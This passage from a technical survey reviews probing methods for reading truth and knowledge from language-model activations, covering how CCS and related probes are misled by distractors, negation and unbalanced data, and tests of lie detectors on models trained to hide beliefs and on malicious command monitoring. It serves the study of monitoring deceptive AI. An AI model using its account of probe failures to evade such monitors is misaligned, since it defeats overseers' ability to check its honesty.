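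In the third experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. Its example answers portrayed her as an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong topic whenever a text is about a company. On the half of the test texts that were about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, although CCS did relatively well on the other topics. CRC-TPC and k-means remained accurate. Laurito and colleagues could not replicate the CCS result with three other models. With Mistral-7B, none of their CCS probes followed Alice. They suggest that a smaller model represents her implied opinion less prominently.

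The fourth experiment changed only the instructions. Using TruthfulQA, the researchers either asked directly whether an answer was true or first told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. They tried two versions of this instruction, one addressed to a fictional Professor Smith. Both improved accuracy with Chinchilla, especially for CRC-TPC and k-means, but the effect was less consistent in the T5 models.

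Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge would not depend on such details. One possible reply is that the instruction makes the model evaluate the answer more carefully. Burns and colleagues had already said that CCS requires a model to actively evaluate whether its input is true, not just be able to.

A similar test by Laurito and colleagues, using Mistral-7B and general factual claims, counts against this reply. Supervised probes scored 81% with the direct question and with each of the two instructions, so the answers were equally readable in all three cases. CRC-TPC scored 66% with the direct question and 79% with either instruction. It seems that the activations contained the answers under all three wordings, but that the wording changed how prominent they were.

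The added words and opinions are artificial, and a careful probe builder would notice them. The 2026 tests by Canavan and colleagues use more natural distractors, including sycophancy and political leaning.

### Failures on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that negation, already part of ordinary language, acted as a distractor. They first used Azaria and Mitchell's method to train supervised probes, small neural networks with three hidden layers, on labelled statements that almost never contained "not". The table shows the probes' accuracy on activations from three late layers of LLaMA-30B. The "retrained" columns are for probes whose training data also included negated statements from the other topic.

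| Layer | Facts (%) | Negated facts (%) | Negated facts, retrained (%) | Companies (%) | Negated companies (%) | Negated companies, retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

Five of the six original probes did worse than chance on negated statements. Adding negations from another topic to the training data raised accuracy, but only to between 53% and 63%.

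The researchers then trained CCS on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The loss was as low as 0.003, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers, the average output was at least 0.97 for statements without "not" and below 0.04 for statements with it. Most of these probes had therefore learned to detect negation, even though the researchers had centred and scaled each group separately.

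These figures come from a probe with one hidden layer of 100 units. Such a probe can use differences in shape between the two groups, which centring and scaling do not remove. A linear probe is less able to do this because its average score is the same in both groups. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes with various methods, so the hidden layer may not fully explain the results.

Their conceptual objection would still apply even if better normalisation removed the effect of "not". For any property P, such as being commonly believed, the probability that a sentence is true and has P and the probability that it is false or lacks P add up to one. A pair of outputs can therefore satisfy this rule without tracking truth alone.

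CCS applies the same probe to both members of a pair, so a probe that detected the combination "true and commonly believed" would not always reach zero loss. When the true answer is not commonly believed, neither answer has both properties, so the probe would output 0 for both members and have a loss of 1. To reach zero loss, it would have to treat the two members differently, as in the first theorem. The simpler property "is commonly believed" avoids this problem when people believe exactly one of the two answers. It then satisfies the loss as well as truth does, so the objection still holds.

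Supervised training has a similar problem. People can label only statements whose truth they can determine, so every true statement in the training set is also verifiable, and correct labels cannot distinguish "true" from "true and verifiable". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a follow-up, treats coherence as evidence that a representation is belief-like, but predicts that removing other properties that coincide with truth will be harder than adding negations to a dataset.

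### Truth and polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation for the failure of the supervised probes. They approximate the activation of a statement as

average for its dataset + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P points from false to true for statements without "not" and from true to false for negated ones.

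With equal numbers of true and false statements, a difference of means trained only on statements without "not" gives the direction t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the step from false to true is along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two vectors is

‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

If t_G and t_P are equally long, the probe cannot separate true from false negated statements. If t_P is longer, the probe scores false negated statements higher than true ones, which could explain the accuracies of about 40%.

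Training on equal numbers of statements with and without "not" cancels t_P. If a share s of the statements contains "not", the learned direction is t_G + (1 − 2s)t_P. The 550 negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data for Levinstein and Herrmann's retrained probes for facts, so t_P kept 93% of its weight. This may be why retraining helped so little. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes instead that success on negations depends more on the language model than on the probe.

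In LLaMA3-8B, the general direction separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues found a similar two-dimensional subspace in five other models. The two dimensions explained more than 60% of the variance in average activations for true and false statements, but only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. A method that searches for high-variance directions can therefore find many other features first.

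The model explains the supervised failures but not the CCS ones. Negating a statement changes the sign of both τ and p, so τp t_P is the same for both members of the pair. That component cancels in the difference between them, and the consistency term penalises any probe that relies on it. A separate feature for the word "not" is a more likely cause of the CCS failure.

That failure is not inevitable either. Bürger and colleagues trained CCS on the same type of pair, using a middle layer of LLaMA3-8B, and it averaged 84.8% accuracy on new topics. Its accuracy was unstable, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over 20 runs, compared with 0.7 for logistic regression.

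Their supervised method, which learns t_G and a separate direction for polarity, also correctly classified 94% of clear lies and honest replies in role-playing scenarios, compared with 73% for CCS. Later evidence limits what one can conclude from such tests. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, including two activation probes, on models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict their statements. Both probes did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

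### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distractors before training a probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, has four steps:

1. Average the two activations of each pair.
2. Group the averages with a clustering algorithm.
3. Within each cluster, centre and scale the "Yes" versions, and then do the same separately for the "No" versions.
4. Train CCS or CRC-TPC on the result.

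Averaging the two members of a pair cancels anything that is opposite between them, including truth, so the clusters form around what the members share, such as Alice's opinion.

Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and the second is 3 if the answer matches Alice's opinion and −3 if it doesn't. If Alice's opinion is random, the "positive" versions of four reviews have the activations (1, 3), (−1, 3), (1, −3) and (−1, −3). Their mean is (0, 0), so ordinary centring changes nothing. Both entries have opposite signs within every pair, but the second varies more. Both reach the ratio eigenproblem's maximum of 2, so solving it doesn't favour either one.

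The first two reviews, for which Alice said "positive", form one cluster with mean (0, 3). Subtracting that mean leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Subtracting the other cluster's mean, (0, −3), leaves the same two points. The points no longer encode the match with Alice's opinion, but they still encode truth.

The table shows average accuracy on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

| Method | Added words, ordinary centring (%) | Added words, cluster normalisation (%) | Alice's opinion, ordinary centring (%) | Alice's opinion, cluster normalisation (%) |
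|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 77 | 56 | 77 |
| CRC-TPC | 51 | 81 | 68 | 69 |

Supervised probes scored 94% with the added words and 85% with Alice's opinion, so cluster normalisation closed more than half of the gap between them and CCS in both cases. It usually helped across six models, though less with Alice's opinion than with the added words, and it made the Phi-2 probes worse in the opinion experiment. Only a few of the Mistral-7B probes followed Alice with ordinary centring, so removing her opinion may not fully explain the improvement there.

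The user does not need to know what the distractor is or how many clusters to expect, because HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters. The algorithm needs a minimum cluster size, which Laurito and colleagues set to five. They also assume that a pair's average contains no information about truth.

Correct answers must also be reasonably balanced within each cluster, for the same reason that ordinary centring needs a balanced dataset. Balancing the whole dataset does not ensure this, especially when a cluster may hold only five pairs.

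The procedure does not remove every distractor. If sentiment is opposite within each pair, as in many COPA questions, it cancels when the pair is averaged and cannot form clusters. The procedure also leaves in place a feature that indicates truth after "Banana" but falsehood after "Shed", because its average is zero within each cluster. A probe that used this feature would be right on half of the questions and wrong on the rest.

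Cluster normalisation also made almost no difference in the test with different instructions, changing accuracy by at most one point. Laurito and colleagues conclude that the method does not solve the problem of separating a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

### Which feature the probe found

A low loss on the training pairs alone is weak evidence of anything. If the loss is also low on new pairs, the probe has found a feature that differs consistently within pairs and is salient enough for training to find. We need evidence other than the loss to decide whether that feature is truth.

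Burns has suggested that a model may contain only a few truth-like features, so one could list them and work out which represents its knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people should help a model predict internet text, and that each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own. Stricter consistency requirements might then exclude a probe that detects the word "Banana" but not one that tracks a coherent character's beliefs. This remains a conjecture because the experiments with Alice do not establish that the probes read a character's beliefs.

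Those experiments can distinguish a probe that tracks sentiment from one that tracks Alice's opinion because the researchers chose her opinion at random and scored every probe against both the correct answers and her opinion. A probe that always followed her would score 100% on her opinion and about 50% on sentiment. If Alice had been right about 95% of the reviews, the same probe would have scored 95% on sentiment, and its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

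## General additions: paraphrases, easy labels and ensembles

When truth and a distractor both have opposite values within every pair, the CCS loss does not favor truth over the distractor. Researchers have looked for ways to favor truth without knowing the distractor in advance. EleutherAI added paraphrases, because rewording a statement does not change whether it is true. Canavan and colleagues added correct labels from an easier task, and also combined many probes in the hope that at least one tracks truth.

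### The VINC-S objective

EleutherAI developed VINC-S (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision) in 2023 as a follow-up to CCS. It extends CRC-TPC, whose objective is A − 2C, where A is the variance of the scores and C is the covariance between the two members of a pair. VINC-S weights these two terms separately and adds terms for invariance and supervision.

The method needs several paraphrases of each statement and of its negation. It computes A and C from the average activation of each set of paraphrases. Let V be the typical variance of the scores within a set, added over statements and negations, and let G be the gap between the average scores of true and false examples that have labels. The probe direction is the w of length one that maximises

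αA − βV − 2γC + δG²,

where the four weights are zero or positive.

| Term | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| αA (variance) | Scores that differ widely between statements |
| −βV (invariance) | The same score for every paraphrase of a statement |
| −2γC (negative covariance) | Opposite scores for a statement and its negation |
| δG² (supervision) | A large gap between labelled true and false examples |

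Several earlier methods are special cases of this objective. When α = γ and the other weights are zero, it is the CRC-TPC objective. When only δ is above zero, the solution is the difference of means, and when only γ is above zero, the problem becomes the difference eigenproblem.

Each term can be written as wᵀMw for some symmetric matrix M, so their weighted sum has the same form and the best w is an eigenvector of the combined matrix. This combined matrix depends only on means and covariances, which a program can update as new activations arrive without storing the old ones.

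In the three-axis example from the section on closed-form objectives, CRC-TPC selected a noise entry of ±4 over a truth entry of ±1, because the noise had a D of 32 and truth had 4. Paraphrases can correct this if the noise depends on the wording and varies independently across them. Averaging over four paraphrases reduces the noise's A from 32 to 8, which is still above truth's 4, but the noise also has an expected V of 32, while truth has a V of zero. With α = β = γ = 1, the objective is 4 for truth, 0 for topic and −24 for noise, so truth scores highest. Any β above 0.125 would be enough.

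These three values are also the eigenvalues of the combined matrix. The solution is the eigenvector with the most positive eigenvalue, but EleutherAI warns that some algorithms return the one with the largest absolute value, which here would be the noise axis.

Paraphrases help only against features that change with the wording. Rewording a statement doesn't change whether people commonly believe it or whether a character in the prompt endorses it, so V is zero for these features too.

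The supervised term does not determine which end of the direction means "true", because G² is the same for w and −w. EleutherAI chose the sign using AUROC on labelled examples.

### VINC-S on models trained to make errors

EleutherAI tested the method on models that can give the right answer but sometimes give a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) had built 12 datasets and fine-tuned models on them to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". They found that simple probes could recover the correct answer in Bob's prompts, even for harder problems than those in the training data.

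The VINC-S team trained probes on Alice's easier questions and measured AUROC on Bob's harder ones. A probe that tracks what the model is about to say should fail this test. Before training, the team used LEACE to erase linearly readable information about which member of the pair and which paraphrase each activation came from. They scored each question by taking the difference between the two members' scores and averaging it over the paraphrases.

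The table gives the average AUROC over all layers, for paraphrases that shared a standard outer template.

| Objective | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference of means | 0.630 |
| CRC-TPC | 0.611 |

The best settings all included the variance term and left out negative covariance. They beat the difference of means by less than 0.02, and the true gap is probably even smaller because these settings were the best of a sweep over many combinations of weights. EleutherAI calls all the effects small and the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

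The results for individual terms are less clear. At the earliest layer where a probe performs near its best, almost any combination of terms worked as long as it gave full weight to variance. Across all layers, the negative covariance term hurt performance, though adding variance partly offset this. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly. Supervision helped somewhat, but no more than variance did.

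The team had expected variance to be useless, because truth doesn't require it. Its importance here fits the earlier finding that the confidence term helps CCS by pulling it towards high-variance directions. The harm from negative covariance is harder to reconcile with Schouten and Bloem's results, in which that term alone did as well as CRC-TPC on most datasets and much better on some. The test may partly explain the discrepancy. EleutherAI notes that the contrast pairs end with an answer, while the fine-tuning had shaped the models' activations at the end of the question, so the probes learned from activations unlike those the fine-tuning had shaped.

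Using paraphrases to score a question is separate from rewarding invariance to them in training. EleutherAI reports that combining scores across paraphrases had a large effect on performance, and that subtracting the scores of the two members of a contrast pair was often necessary. All the probes in the comparison used combined scores, so the table shows only what the training terms add beyond that.

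EleutherAI points out that Burns and colleagues also found the invariance term unhelpful in their weak-to-strong experiments. EleutherAI still considers the term worth another try, since more capable models may treat paraphrases more similarly. Laurito and colleagues made the unsupervised version, VINC, the default method in the CCS-Lib package. They describe it as faster to train than CCS.

### Adding labelled examples from an easier task

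Canavan and colleagues combine unlabelled hard examples and labelled easy ones in one loss:

L = CCS loss on the hard pairs + λ × cross-entropy on the easy examples,

where λ sets the weight of the easy task.

Suppose the activation for a hard example has a truth entry of ±1 and a distractor entry of ±2. Each entry changes sign between the two members of a pair, and the two entries have the same sign on half of the questions. In easy examples, the distractor entry is always 0. The table compares four linear probes without a bias.

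| Weights (truth, distractor) | CCS loss, hard pairs | Cross-entropy, easy examples | Answers on hard questions follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0.00004 | 0.007 | Truth |
| (−5, 0) | 0.00004 | 5.007 | The opposite of truth |
| (0, 5) | Almost 0 | 0.693 | The distractor |
| (5, 5) | 0.00002 | 0.007 | The distractor |

The easy labels rule out the probe that ignores truth and the reversed probe. Ruling out the reversed probe means that the combined loss determines the sign, which CCS alone does not. The easy labels don't rule out the last probe, which classifies every easy example correctly and has a lower CCS loss than the truth probe. When the two features disagree, its distractor score of 10 outweighs its truth score of 5.

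This happens because the easy examples contain no distractor, so they cannot penalise weight on it. A penalty on large weights would favour (5, 0) over (5, 5) in this example. Easy examples in which the distractor varies independently of truth would also help, but choosing them requires knowing what the distractor is.

### Weighting an ensemble of probes

An ensemble adds up the scores of many probes. Canavan and colleagues used 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or the leading principal components of the pair differences. They hoped that one of these directions would correspond to truth even if the most salient one did not.

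A weighted sum of linear scores is itself a linear score, because a₁(w₁·x) + a₂(w₂·x) = (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂)·x. The ensemble is therefore no more flexible than a single linear probe. It is another way of choosing a direction, and for given probes, the weights a₁ and a₂ determine that direction.

Consensus weighting adds probes to the ensemble one at a time, without using labels. Each new probe gets a weight of 1 if its predictions agree with the current ensemble's on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise. This stops probes with opposite signs from cancelling each other out.

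Agreement between probes is weak evidence of truth, since they may both track a distractor. Consensus weighting tends to favour salient features. If the scores are normally distributed, two probes agree on more than half of the examples exactly when their scores are positively correlated. Adding a random direction, with its sign chosen so that it agrees with the ensemble on most examples, therefore moves the ensemble on average towards directions in which the differences vary most. Repeating this step resembles the power method, a standard algorithm for finding the top principal component.

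The rule has little information to use for principal components, because their scores are uncorrelated by construction. Under the same normality assumption, each component agrees with the ensemble about half the time, so its sign is close to arbitrary. Real scores are not exactly normal, so agreement may still carry some information.

The other scheme uses the easy task to set the weights. Each probe's weight is proportional to

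e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1),

where the AUROC is measured on the easy examples. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 has about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. Since the weights are always positive, a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 has almost no weight, although reversing its sign would make it as good as the one at 0.9.

A probe's influence on an ensemble also depends on how widely its scores vary. Canavan and colleagues scaled all the probes to equal variance on the training set so that a few high-variance directions would not dominate. This made the ensembles worse on the one dataset where they tested it.

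### How the 2026 study tested these methods

Canavan and colleagues used pretrained Llama 3.1 models that had not been further trained as assistants. They used the 8-billion-parameter version for most experiments and the 70-billion-parameter version for questions without a settled answer, and tested both on malicious computer commands. Except for the ceilings, no method could use information about the distractors, the class balance or which questions had an objective answer.

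| Method | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting (baseline) | Nothing beyond the question |
| Few-shot prompting with random labels (baseline) | Hard examples with random labels in the prompt |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | Hard examples with the model's own earlier answers in the prompt |
| Few-shot prompting with correct labels (ceiling) | Hard examples with correct labels in the prompt |
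| Random probe (baseline) | Nothing |
| CCS and CRC-TPC | Unlabelled hard pairs |
| Easy-task probe | Labelled comparisons of two numbers |
| Supervised probe (ceiling) | Hard examples with correct labels |
| Combined loss | Unlabelled hard pairs and labelled comparisons |
| Ensemble with consensus weights | Unlabelled hard pairs |
| Ensemble with easy-task weights | Labelled comparisons, plus unlabelled hard pairs for principal components |

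Bootstrapped prompting repeats the labelling several times, each time putting the previous round's answers into the prompts. It comes from a companion study by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, where it often produced labels about as accurate as those of an algorithm that needs more computation. That algorithm searches for labels that, according to the model, are logically consistent and easy to predict from one another.

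The team chose signs by AUROC and also used correct answers to select the layer, reading activations from the one where CCS worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems. Both choices make the unsupervised probes look better than they would in practice.

### Salient distractors

The simplest test used the GSM8K mathematics problems. Each prompt showed one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to decide which was which. The researchers then added a feature that had no relation to correctness:

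- A remark that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random.
- Extra or altered punctuation in one solution.
- One solution rewritten in the past or future tense.

The professor's remark cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Altering the punctuation left most methods within 5 points of their original accuracy, and altering the tense left most within 2. A method that is 80% accurate without the remark would lose 10 points if it gave the professor's answer on a third of all questions and was right on half of those.

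Canavan and colleagues suggest that the remark does the most damage because it is the most salient of the three features. They do not measure salience independently of the damage, so this remains a hypothesis. Cluster normalisation had helped against similar distractors in earlier work, but it did not appreciably improve CCS or CRC-TPC here. Perhaps this is because the number the professor names differs between questions, so the activations don't cluster clearly by the solution he endorses.

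Two further datasets contain naturally occurring distractors. LIAR consists of political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the factual ones. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, this was still true of every method except the principal-component ensembles.

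Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, labelled for toxicity, sexual explicitness and other attributes. Every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers to the explicitness question that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The principal-component ensembles failed to avoid the distractor on Civil Comments, bootstrapped prompting had failed to do so on LIAR, and the combined loss failed on both datasets.

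The success on LIAR is also limited. The ensembles' answers matched factual correctness better than political leaning, but they could have done so without matching either very well.

The probe trained only on number comparisons also followed political leaning. Its training data contained no political statements, so the distractor cannot have influenced its training. The direction it learned may overlap with a direction for political leaning. This overlap would not affect its outputs on statements about numbers, but would strongly affect them on political statements. Alternatively, the model's own judgement of political statements may depend on their leaning, in which case even a perfect method for reading that judgement would give biased answers.

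### Unbalanced training sets

On GSM8K, CRC-TPC, like CCS, did worse when every training solution was correct but not when every one was incorrect. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that incorrect solutions vary in how wrong they are, from a small slip to nonsense, whereas correct solutions have no such variation. If the model represents how wrong a solution is, those differences would remain after centring and still lie along the truth direction.

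The Ctrl-Z data are closer to a monitoring task. Each example is a sequence of ten computer commands, and the malicious sequences download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. The team kept 3,438 sequences, about two thirds of them safe, from 157 tasks, and used different tasks for training and testing. They trained on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, and measured how well each method ranked safe test sequences above malicious ones.

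When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only the easy-task probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. This probe was trained only on number comparisons, so the balance of the command data could not affect it. With the smaller model, it reached only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS achieved with balanced training data.

On the larger model, the combined loss did worse than training on the easy labels alone. It used the same easy labels plus unlabelled command sequences, but its AUROC did not exceed 0.75, so adding the CCS term lowered the AUROC by at least 0.12. When nearly all the unlabelled examples belong to one class, leaving them out can be better than using them. Weighting an ensemble by the easy task also did not match the easy-task probe's AUROC.

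Unsupervised methods scored low on this task even with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same team, attributes the low scores to salient irrelevant features such as answer length. The data also contain an unintended clue, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A probe could gain some accuracy by recognising the weaker model's style, so the scores may overstate how well these methods detect malice.

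### Questions with no settled answer

A probe's output should be uncertain on some questions. To test whether it is, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with liberal and conservative value statements. They used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the political statements as answers to questions, matching the format of the mathematics, and to remove checkable claims. A good method should score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and political statements in between.

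They measured this with relative confidence, the share of the variance in all the scores that comes from differences among the mathematics scores:

relative confidence = (V_m/2) / (V_m/2 + V_p/2 + (μ_m − μ_p)²/4).

V_m and V_p are the variances of the mathematics and political scores, and μ_m and μ_p are their means. If the mathematics scores are 4 and −4 and the political scores are 1 and −1, relative confidence is 8/8.5, or 94%. If the political scores are also 4 and −4, relative confidence is 50%.

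Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method, including the combined loss and the ensembles, stayed below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics problems. When the two means are equal, a value below 60% implies that the standard deviation of the political scores is at least 82% of that of the mathematics scores.

Relative confidence can also be low for another reason. If the mathematics scores are 4 and −4 but every political statement scores 10, relative confidence is 8/33, or 24%, even though the probe does not distinguish between political statements. CCS failed in roughly this way, by separating mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the mathematics solutions well but was overconfident about politics and classified all the liberal answers as correct. The principal-component ensemble with easy-task weights did poorly on the mathematics itself.

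The supervised ceiling avoided these problems because the team trained it to output 0.5 for political statements. This suggests that a linear probe can express the right kind of uncertainty if it is trained to. Neither part of the combined loss trains the probe to do this, because the CCS term penalises intermediate outputs and the number comparisons all have definite answers.

### Methods the study left out

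Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or any of the losses for weak labels, such as the auxiliary confidence loss. They say those losses reward confidence in a similar way, which makes similar failures plausible but does not demonstrate them. They also acknowledge that some of their datasets are artificial. The clearest case is the mixture of mathematics and politics, where the two kinds of text differ so much that some methods simply separated the two. The study also does not cover models that deliberately interfere with the probe.

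For unbalanced data, they suggest labelling the training set roughly with a weak classifier and resampling it to even out the classes, but they did not try this. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sequences are malicious and the classifier is right 90% of the time on each class. It would flag 9 malicious sequences and 99 safe ones. Sampling equally from the flagged and unflagged groups would raise the malicious share from 1% to about 4%, which is still far from balanced. A classifier that responds to a distractor would also select examples by that distractor, and could make it more salient in the resampled data.

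## Choosing an objective and checking the probe

The choice of objective depends on what labels exist. *How well do truth probes generalise?* sorts eight methods by whether they use true-or-false labels and whether they use grouped data, such as contrast pairs. A builder can check both before training anything, and then work in this order:

1. Identify the labelling situation.
2. Choose a first objective and a cheap rival.
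3. Fix the layer and token without using test labels.
4. Fit the probe several times.
5. Set the sign with a few trusted labels.
6. Compare the probe with baselines.
7. Test it on inputs that differ from the training data.

### A first objective and a rival

| Available data | First objective | Cheap rival | What the first objective assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels | Logistic regression with a weight penalty | Difference of means | Nothing else in the data predicts the labels as well as the concept does |
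| Weak labels with random errors | Cross-entropy with a weight penalty | Difference of means | The activations do not reveal which labels are wrong |
| Weak labels with systematic errors | Auxiliary confidence loss | Cross-entropy | The probe learns the concept before the labeller's errors |
| Oriented pairs, for a monitor that sees single inputs | Logistic regression on single activations | Difference of means | Only the concept differs consistently within pairs |
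| Oriented pairs, for a probe that compares two inputs | Pairwise logistic loss | Difference of means | Only the concept differs consistently within pairs |
| Pairs in unknown order | Difference eigenproblem | CRC-TPC | The concept is the strongest contrast within pairs, and the classes are balanced |
| Labelled easy examples and unlabelled hard pairs | Cross-entropy on the easy examples | Difference eigenproblem on the hard pairs | The concept has the same direction in both tasks |

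The third row has the weakest support, because most tests of the confidence loss involved training whole models rather than probes. For pairs in unknown order, the difference eigenproblem comes before CCS because it matched CCS where CCS was reliable and does not depend on a random start. In the last row, easy labels from more sources may not help much, because when Canavan and colleagues added other simple datasets to their number comparisons, early results on mathematics problems were similar to those from the number comparisons alone.

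### Layer, token and repeated fits

Middle layers are a reasonable default for models that generate text. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), Mallen and Belrose found that probes on these layers transferred well to harder questions and untruthful contexts, with both supervised and unsupervised losses.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares layers by the variance between the true and false classes divided by the variance within them. This ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks, so a layer chosen on an easy task may not suit a harder one. The paper also measures how much of the truth-related variance the general truth direction t_G and the polarity-dependent direction t_P explain at each layer. In early layers t_P dominates, at layer 12 each explains about a third, and by layer 16 t_G explains more. A probe on a very early layer is therefore likely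 to fail on negated statements whatever its loss.

Computing the ratio requires labels, which can come from a small validation set separate from the test set. Without labels, one can fix a middle layer in advance or compare layers by D/A on held-out pairs, though a strong distractor would also raise D/A. For pairs, the last token of the candidate answer is the natural one to read first, and the full stop after it can serve as a check.

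CCS needs several random starts and some penalty on the weights. When Roger removed the penalty in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, the CCS loss on test data became much worse and accuracy fell somewhat. Closed-form and convex objectives give the same direction on every run, so the equivalent of trying several starts is to refit them on random halves of the training questions.

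Disagreement between two fitted probes limits their average accuracy, and this limit can be calculated without labels. Suppose the probes give different answers to 30% of yes-no questions. Exactly one of them is right on each of those questions, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 85%. In general, if they disagree on a share d of the questions, the limit is 1 − d/2. The same calculation works for comparing a probe trained with the first objective to one trained with its rival. Agreement is less informative, because both probes may follow the same distractor. For pairs, several large eigenvalues also suggest that more than one feature is competing.

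### Setting the sign

A few trusted labels can determine the probe's sign if the probe is accurate enough. The builder picks the sign that agrees with most of the labels. With 21 labels, this choice is wrong when the correctly oriented probe gets 10 or fewer right. Under a binomial distribution, the probability of this is about 2.6% for a probe that is 70% accurate and 17% for one that is 60% accurate. Reducing the 17% to 2.6% takes about 91 labels.

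The labels should come from a random sample of the inputs the probe will be used on. In tests by Moustafa and colleagues, probes with the correct sign for their training data had AUROCs below 0.2 on one kind of lie.

However, twenty-one labels are too few to measure accuracy. A 70% accurate probe gets about 15 right on average, but random guessing also gets 15 or more right about 8% of the time if we choose whichever sign scores better on those labels.

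Many studies choose the sign on the test set instead. On 400 items, the accuracy of a coin-flip classifier has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and its average distance from 50% is about 0.8 times that, or 2 points. Choosing the better sign therefore gives an expected accuracy of 52%, as mentioned earlier. Also keeping the best of 32 layers raises this to about 56%, or 62% with only 100 test items. These figures treat the layers as independent, but neighbouring layers usually give similar answers, which makes the increase smaller. Choosing the layer and sign on one half of the labelled items and measuring accuracy on the other half avoids this inflation.

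### Baselines

| Comparison | Informative result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, with the same rule for choosing the sign | The probe is clearly better | The pairs and the choice of sign explain the accuracy without training |
| The model's zero-shot answers, calibrated | The probe is clearly better | Simply asking the model would work as well |
| A probe trained on shuffled labels | This probe stays at chance | Memorisation or leakage between training and test data explains the accuracy |
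| A probe trained on correct labels (the ceiling) | This probe is accurate | The layer lacks the concept in a linearly readable form |

A probe's result can look weaker when the baseline is random directions instead of chance. Suppose a probe is 80% accurate, random directions average 75%, and the ceiling set by training on labels is 95%. The probe has covered two thirds of the distance from chance (50%) to the ceiling, but only a quarter of the distance from the random-direction average.

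*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clean result with shuffled labels. It trains probes on small models that track parity, nested brackets or the reordering of three items. For each task and layer, it also trains control probes on labels shuffled between whole sequences. The control probes' average accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy of guessing from a token's position alone, while the real probes reached 94% to 100%.

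An unsupervised objective doesn't use labels, so shuffling them cannot test it. One could instead shuffle the pairing during training, joining the "Yes" version of one question to the "No" version of another. If accuracy on properly paired test questions stays the same, the pairing contributed nothing.

Prompts with examples need their own baseline. Shrivastava and colleagues found that examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correctly labelled examples. If zero-shot prompting scored 60% and many correctly labelled examples scored 90%, examples with random labels would score between 76% and 88%. A probe that beats zero-shot prompting may therefore lose to a prompt that only shows the model the format of the task.

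### Letting the model label the data

A stronger rival is to have the model label the data itself. Wen and colleagues do this with internal coherence maximisation (ICM), the method of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM searches for a set of labels with a high score

U = αP − I.

P is the mutual predictability of the labels. To compute it, the method hides each label in turn, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and sums the log probabilities the model assigns to the hidden labels. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both labelled as true.

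The paper illustrates this with two claims, "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code", each paired with its reverse. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, four labellings are possible. The labels are easiest for the model to predict when honesty and correct code both count as more harmless. Reversing every label is also logically consistent, but it scores lower because it conflicts with the meaning of "harmless". The task's wording therefore determines the sign, which the CCS loss leaves undetermined.

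The search typically starts from eight examples with random labels. At each step, it draws an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and slowly declines. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. The method needs two to four steps per example on average.

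Predictability contributes most to accuracy, but it isn't always enough on its own. Removing the contradiction checks lowered accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every example the same label.

The table compares accuracies with Llama 3 models, using the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter one for the other two datasets. The last three columns show accuracies after fine-tuning the model on labels from different sources. The CCS figures are for the best layer and whichever sign gave the higher accuracy.

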